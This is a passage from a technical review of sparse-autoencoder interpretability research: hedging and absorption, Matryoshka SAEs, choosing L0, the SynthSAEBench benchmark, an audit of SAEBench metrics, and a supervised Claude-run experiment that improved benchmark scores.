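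- When those two figures were reversed, the latent included a negative amount of f₂. The penalty couldn't remove this, because a negative component doesn't make the latent fire more often.

With a second latent, the SAE recovered both features in the two correlated cases, but when the features form a strict hierarchy, a second latent leads to absorption.

### Measuring hedging in language models

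Nobody can measure the tilt directly in a real model, but researchers can test a prediction. If an SAE gains its first latent for a concept, the older latents should lose any component they had along that concept's direction.

Chanin and colleagues looked at one such case by adding a single latent to an SAE of width 8,192 on Gemma-2-2b. The new latent fired on references to CSS, the code that sets a web page's appearance. The existing latent that lost the largest component in the new latent's direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link to CSS files. The two concepts are closely related, as the account predicts.

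Chanin and colleagues also measure the effect over a whole SAE, with a quantity called hedging degree. They train an SAE on 250 million tokens, add 64 latents, and train it on another 250 million. A copy without the new latents gets the same further training, so that any difference between the two comes from the additions. For each original latent i, let δᵢ be the difference between its decoder directions in the two SAEs. The hedging degree is the average, over all the original latents, of

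‖projection of δᵢ onto the new latents‖ − ‖projection of δᵢ onto 64 random directions‖

A value above zero means the old latents changed along the new directions more than chance would explain. The measure uses the decoder because absorption by a new latent should change the old latent's encoder but not its decoder direction.

The team measured hedging in SAEs with widths from 128 to 65,536. Hedging fell as width increased and was much greater at widths of 4,096 and below, but every SAE showed some. Since even SAEs with millions of latents seem to miss some concepts, Chanin and colleagues expect hedging to be normal in SAEs for language models, though they tested only small models and no SAEs that wide.

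Mixed latents would plausibly be worse at both tasks in AxBench. A latent that includes part of another concept responds to the wrong things when used as a detector and pushes the model towards something unintended when used for steering. But the evidence that hedging explains the SAEs' losses is indirect. Hedging degree shows that existing latents shift when new ones are added, but the paper doesn't show that SAEs with less hedging come closer to linear probes. The bad labels account for much of the detection gap in AxBench. And in the synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues, most SAE designs failed even though the features were independent and the SAEs had a latent for each one, so at least one serious problem has a cause other than hedging.

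In an earlier forum post, Chanin and colleagues proposed "snap loss" as a fix for hedging. It switches late in training from the squared error to the unsquared length of the error. In the example above, a small tilt then adds about 0.3θ to the loss and removes only about 0.1θ, so the correct latent is stable. Snap loss worked in simple toy models but failed when the correlations were stronger, and it made no clear difference to SAEs on Gemma-2-2b. They concluded that hedging in real models is probably either very large or too small to notice.

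### Matryoshka SAEs and the trade-off

Widening an SAE reduces hedging but increases absorption, and narrowing it does the opposite, so adjusting the width cannot fix both problems.

Matryoshka SAEs seemed to avoid this. They order their latents in nested groups, like Russian dolls, and add up the losses of all the groups:

L = Σ (reconstruction error using only the first m latents), for m = m₁, m₂, …, full width

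Designs with a sparsity penalty also apply it at each level. If a "starts with S" latent in the smallest group stops firing on "short", that group has to rebuild the word without its first letter, and its error rises.

But the smallest group is itself a very narrow SAE, so it hedges. Posting on a forum as chanind, Chanin noticed this in Noa Nabeshima's toy Matryoshka SAE, where parent latents included a small amount of their children's directions. Nabeshima wondered whether this was a mistake. If a parent concept usually appears with one of its children, a latent that points to the middle of those cases could be a reasonable summary of them. This is a fair question about what an SAE should learn, but someone who wants the direction the model uses for the parent alone would still get the wrong one.

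Hedging adds some of the child's direction to the parent latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts some. Chanin and colleagues therefore multiplied each group's loss by its own weight β, hoping the two errors would cancel. They call the result a balance Matryoshka SAE. It is an ordinary Matryoshka SAE if every weight is 1, and a standard SAE if only the full-width loss has a nonzero weight.

In a toy model with one parent and three equally common children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner group gave an almost perfect SAE. The team had started training from the correct solution, so the result shows that this solution is nearly stable but doesn't show that training would find it. When the children fired in 2%, 20% and 50% of the cases where the parent fired, no single weight worked for all three. The best compromise, about 0.17, left slight absorption of the rarest child and slight hedging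 of the most common one.

On Gemma-2-2b, the team trained SAEs with groups of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents. Each group's weight was a fixed multiple of the next larger group's, and the team trained ten SAEs from different random starts for each multiplier. SAEs with a multiplier of about 0.75, which gives the smallest group a weight of 0.32, did better than both a standard SAE and an ordinary Matryoshka SAE at detecting a concept with one latent, avoiding needless splitting, and disrupting one concept's probe without harming the others. Their absorption also stayed low. Another measure, which tests how well deleting a few latents removes an unwanted concept from a biased probe, kept improving at higher multipliers. Chanin and colleagues couldn't fully explain the difference, since this measure should agree with the test of disrupting one probe. Chanin later examined how reliable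 such scores are.

The experiment compared SAEs only with one another, so it does not show how much of the gap to linear probes the new weights would close. Because different children need different weights, Chanin and colleagues suggest that a future version could learn a separate weight for each latent.

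## Mid-2025 to 2026: setting sparsity correctly and telling good SAEs from bad

In *Sparse but Wrong*, which first appeared in August 2025, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an SAE can also hedge when it has enough latents but too few of them can fire at once. They think that L0 has a correct value, and that an SAE trained far from it learns the wrong latents. Other papers on SAEs usually plot reconstruction error against L0 and treat L0 as a trade-off, in which any reasonably low value is as good as another.

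### Why a low L0 produces mixed latents

Suppose an SAE has one latent for each of two concepts with perpendicular directions f₁ and f₂, but only one latent can fire on each input. To use invented numbers, let f₁ appear alone on 30% of inputs, f₂ alone on 10%, and both together on 20%, always with strength 1. If the latents match the concepts, the SAE loses one concept whenever both are present, so its expected error is 0.20. If the first latent tilts towards f₂ by an angle θ, the expected error is

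E(θ) = 0.3 sin²θ + 0.2(1 − sin 2θ)

This is lowest at a tilt of about 27°, where the error is only 0.10, so training again favours a mixed latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove the general point for a two-latent SAE of this kind. They also show that when L0 is too low, the correct solution is not a local minimum, so training moves away from it even if it starts there.

They saw this in a toy model with five features, each present on 40% of inputs, so that two were active on average. One feature tended to occur with each of the other four. At an L0 of 2, a BatchTopK SAE recovered all five. At 1.8, an SAE that started from the correct solution mixed some of the first feature into the latents for the other four. When the first feature tended to be absent if the others were present, those latents picked up a negative amount of it. Negative correlations are everywhere in language, so a latent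 for French poetry might contain a meaningless negative amount of "Harry Potter". With no correlation there was no mixing. (The proof predicts mixing whenever two features ever occur together, perhaps because it leaves out the SAE's biases.)

A larger toy model had 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. An SAE with 50 latents and an L0 of 11 recovered every feature. An SAE trained at an L0 of 5 learned latents that mixed features, and had a squared error of 2.73. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then built an SAE by hand from the true features and limited it to the same L0 of 5, and its error was higher, at 4.88. Anyone who compared these two SAEs on a plot of sparsity against reconstruction would reject the correct one, along with a training method that produced it.

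An L0 that is too high does a different kind of damage. At an L0 of 18, many latents in the 50-feature model were still correct. At 5, every latent was mixed, with the worst mixing in latents for common features. The damage from a low L0 is also harder to undo. When the two researchers started training at an L0 of 20 and gradually lowered it to 11, the SAE recovered the features, but when they started at 2 and raised it to 11, many latents were still wrong at the end. Mixed latents reduce the error at low L0, so training settles on them. At high L0, training has no such pressure toward mixed latents, and many different solutions reconstruct the input well.

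A high L0 can still ruin an SAE. The companion post *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* used a toy model with 20 features and a true L0 of 5. When the SAE's L0 was 6, some latents were slightly off, and at 8 most were useless. The post also proposes training without knowing the true L0 by adding two reconstruction losses, one with too few active latents and one with too many. With a large enough coefficient balancing the two (20 in this case), the SAE recovered all the features, but the post tests this only on the toy model.

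### Looking for the right L0 in language models

Nobody knows how many concepts are active in a real model, so researchers need an indirect sign that L0 is wrong. The right value also depends on the SAE's width. In the 50-feature model, an SAE with 25 latents did best near an L0 of 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features are active on average. A reader of the companion post asked about models with a nearly endless number of increasingly rare features. Chanin replied that L0 concerns how many are active at the same time, which should be small even if the total is infinite.

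The sign that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose is the average similarity between decoder directions:

c = average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs of latents i and j

Latents that contain parts of the same features point in more similar directions, so c should be lowest when latents mix features the least. In the 50-feature model, c was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b at a range of L0 values. In both models, c rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. SAEs with an L0 near 200 also did best at detecting concepts from a few latents, across more than 100 tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues had assembled. On Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing SAEs, they found that an L0 below 100 is very common, even for large models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most SAEs in use are too sparse.

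A second check suggests that a single L0 may not suit every latent. If latents are mixed, an ordinary activation should have larger projections, both positive and negative, on their decoder directions. In another layer of Gemma, the projections spread widely at L0 values of 10 and 2,000 and much less at 200. At 750, most were even closer to zero, but a separate group was large. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others. This would fit the better probing results of JumpReLU SAEs at high L0, since each JumpReLU latent has its own threshold.

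So 200 seems specific to these SAEs rather than a target for others. In the first-letter study, single latents in the Gemma Scope SAEs had their best average F1 at an L0 of 100 or less. That study used different SAE designs and a much narrower task, so the results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that the best L0 depends on what the SAE is used for.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also have doubts about c. On Gemma, c barely changed over a wide range of L0 values, so it is better at ruling out values that are clearly too low than at finding the best one. It matched the probing results less well at high L0, and finding its minimum requires training many SAEs. They recommend it as one signal among several and think it is most useful where no labelled tests exist, as with models trained on biological or chemical data.

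They also suspect that a low L0 partly explains the weak steering results in AxBench. Adding a mixed latent's direction to an activation could push the model towards a dog, a cat, a bird and a fish at once, a combination that would never occur in training. A negative component is even stranger, because the opposite of a concept's direction may not mean anything.

### Better reconstruction with worse latents

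If reconstruction can favour the wrong SAE, researchers need another way to compare designs. SAEs that use matching pursuit, an old method for finding which directions make up a signal, show how much this matters. Such an SAE has no separate encoder. It picks the latent that best matches the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on what is left. This should help with superposition, because subtracting a concept also removes its interference with the readings of other concepts.

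In December 2025 Chanin trained matching-pursuit SAEs on Gemma-2-2b and compared them with BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs at similar L0 values. The matching-pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction, but they were the worst at detecting concepts and showed the most absorption. The Matryoshka SAEs had the worst reconstruction and the least absorption. Chanin didn't consider this a rigorous study, and with a language model there was no way to check which latents were right.

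Chanin and Garriga-Alonso released SynthSAEBench in February 2026 to make such checks possible. Of its 16,384 known features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees. In these trees, a child can fire only if its parent does, and only one of a parent's four children can fire at a time. Some features are far more common than others, and many are weakly correlated. The standard test uses SAEs with 4,096 latents, on the assumption that SAEs for language models also have fewer latents than there are features to learn. An F1 score measures how well each latent's firing matches that of its closest feature. Another score, MCC, pairs latents with features and averages the cosine similarity between their directions.

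None of the five designs they tested recovered the features perfectly. Ordinary Matryoshka SAEs had the best F1, about 0.88, again despite poor reconstruction. Supervised probes on the same activations reached 0.97, so the gap that Kantamneni and colleagues found in language models also appears when the features are known. Matching-pursuit SAEs again had the best reconstruction but poor latents. When the two researchers put the same features into fewer dimensions, which made the feature directions overlap more, these SAEs reconstructed the data better but matched the features worse. The SAEs' extra flexibility let them lower the error by using chance overlaps between unrelated features.

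### What if real features are not linear?

SynthSAEBench builds every activation as a sum of directions, but real models may not always work this way. Engels, Michaud and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models represent some concepts as circles, which would suit a concept like the days of the week, since Sunday leads back to Monday. If SAEs do badly because this linear view is wrong, better scores on linear data may not help much with real models.

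Chanin and Garriga-Alonso answer that the benchmark is a lower-bound test. SAEs assume linear features, so a design that fails when this assumption holds exactly is unlikely to work on a real model. This is also a good answer to the claim that non-linear features are needed to explain why SAEs fail, since SAEs fail in similar ways on the benchmark, where all features are linear.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is SAE design and training, not the linear hypothesis. The benchmark can't establish this for language models, where both could be at fault. A high score also doesn't show that a design will work on a real model. They acknowledge that they don't know how much correlation, hierarchy or superposition a realistic benchmark should have, and that real networks may contain phenomena nobody has thought to include.

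### Claude's improvements

In March 2026 Chanin asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to raise the benchmark scores and left it running overnight. As the post *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes, Claude worked in a loop in which it chose an idea, wrote the code, ran the experiment and reported the result. By morning F1 had risen from 0.88 to 0.95. Within another day, with occasional suggestions from Chanin, it reached 0.97, level with the supervised probes. Five changes to a Matryoshka SAE produced the gain:

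| Change | What it does | Where the idea came from |
|---|---|---|
| Falling L0 | Starts training with more active latents and gradually lowers the number | An option in Chanin's code that Claude tried unprompted |
| Separated groups | Stops the losses of intermediate groups from altering the smaller groups inside them | An option in Chanin's code, with a hint from Chanin |
| Refined encoder (LISTA) | Corrects the first choice of latents once | Claude, from a 2010 paper |
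| Tilted loss (TERM) | Gives slightly more weight to inputs with a large error | Claude, from a paper on rare concepts |
| Sorting by frequency | Puts the latents that fire most often into the smallest group | Chanin |

The first change fits the earlier toy result that training can recover from a high L0 but not from a low one. The refined encoder impressed Chanin most. It encodes the activation as usual, subtracts the reconstruction and encodes what is left. It then adds 0.3 times the result to the original values and chooses the active latents again.

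An invented example shows why the correction can help. Suppose concept A is present with strength 3, concept C is present with strength 0.5, and concept B is absent. B has a similarity of 0.2 with A, and C is perpendicular to both. The encoder first returns 3 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.5 for C, so if two latents can fire, the SAE picks A and B instead of A and C. The reconstruction wrongly includes 0.6 of B and lacks 0.5 of C. After the correction, B falls to 0.42 and C rises to 0.65, so the SAE picks A and C. Repeating the correction more than about three times made the SAEs overfit, much as matching pursuit does.

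These results suggest that the low F1 scores on the benchmark came from fixable details of training and encoding. Chanin hadn't thought 0.97 was possible, and was surprised that the narrow width didn't lower F1 more. The directions improved less, from a score of 0.78 to 0.84. Chanin also trained a decoder with 4,096 latents whose firing was perfect by construction, and even this scored about 0.87. So a better encoder alone would still leave the directions imperfect, as expected from hedging, and imperfect directions matter more for steering than for detection.

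Claude chose its changes using the same synthetic model used for the final scores, so some of the gain may be specific to that model. One reader warned that this kind of automated research often improves a score by chance. Chanin agreed that this had probably happened to some extent, and planned to test the changes on a range of synthetic models. The probes' F1 of 0.97 was not a true ceiling, since another reader's Claude agents had reached 0.989 with a different method. They switched off latents whose removal would not hurt the reconstruction.

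Chanin could not show that the changes helped on language models. The refined encoder seemed to break SAEs at strength 0.3, and at lower strengths any effect was too small to separate from noise. Some scores also went up while others went down. Chanin thinks sorting by frequency is almost certainly an improvement, but showing this would require training many more SAEs, and a proper test of one change can cost over $1,000 in computing.

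### An audit of the scores

The language-model scores came from SAEBench, a suite by Karvonen, Rager, Chanin and colleagues. In May 2026 Chanin audited six of its measures and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them, Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) and Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR). TPP tests whether deleting a few latents disrupts one concept's probe without harming the probes for other concepts. SCR tests whether deleting a few latents removes an unwanted concept from a biased probe.

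Chanin first ran each measure five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. TPP with 50 deleted latents varied by 23% of its average, while the best measure, a probing test with 113 datasets called sae-probes, varied by only 0.2%. Chanin then tracked the scores as SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2b. With 500 deleted latents, both TPP and SCR fell during training, which would imply that training made the SAEs worse.

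The last check used 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench and a perfect one built from the known features. At the usual setting of 10 deleted latents, TPP had almost no correlation with the direction score (−0.03). SCR had a correlation of 0.65, but the perfect SAE scored below 11 of the trained ones. With 500 deleted latents, SCR's correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score lower.

The other measures did better but were poor at distinguishing similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE from three random starts each, and only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants. Four of the seven measure reconstruction, which is a poor guide to the quality of latents. The other three were sae-probes with one and five latents, and a score from RAVEL, a test that changes one attribute of an entity and checks that its other attributes stay the same. The audit left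 out the absorption score because it diagnoses one fault instead of measuring overall quality.

This weakens the 2025 case for balance Matryoshka SAEs, which weight each group's loss separately. They did well on TPP, among other tests, while SCR puzzlingly kept improving at higher weights. If neither measure is reliable, their disagreement needs no deeper explanation. The remaining evidence is better detection with a single latent, less needless splitting, low absorption and the toy-model result. Single-latent detection is noisy in SAEBench's original version, but Chanin and colleagues had trained ten SAEs at each setting, which should average out much of the noise. The evidence for the particular weights is fairly thin, but support for Matryoshka SAEs in general is stronger because the ordinary version also leads on SynthSAEBench.

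### A result that carried over to a language model

Chanin's later work continues with iterative encoding. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, October 2026), which Chanin co-authored, introduced a design called BeFOND. The paper lists the interpretability company Goodfire AI and University College London as affiliations. It also cites SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench at full width, which were released in 2026 under the account name "chanind-goodfire".

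BeFOND, which has no encoder, estimates how likely each latent is to be active and revises the estimates over several steps, in which latents with overlapping directions suppress one another. Vafaii and colleagues compare this to finding wet grass, which could mean rain or a sprinkler. If the roof is wet too, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less so. They prove that when directions overlap, an encoder that computes each latent from a single fixed projection of the input, as most SAEs do, generally can't make this adjustment exactly. BeFOND also rescales its training updates so that rare features aren't learned much more slowly than common ones.

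On SynthSAEBench, with one latent for every feature, BeFOND beat all the SAE designs tested at recovering both the features' directions and when they fire. On Gemma-2-2B, with about 524,000 latents, it detected concepts from a single latent with an accuracy of 0.789, against 0.774 for a Matryoshka SAE trained on the same amount of data. Its RAVEL score was 0.827, against 0.748 for the best ordinary SAE trained on that amount. It also beat the Gemma Scope SAEs on both tests with 160 times less training data, though each training step takes more computation.

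Both tests are among the few that did well in Chanin's audit, and the gaps are several times larger than the noise it found in those tests. This is better evidence of transfer than Chanin had for Claude's changes. The differences in detection were smaller with five latents. The main comparisons are with other sparse-coding methods, so they don't show how much of the gap to ordinary linear probes BeFOND has closed.
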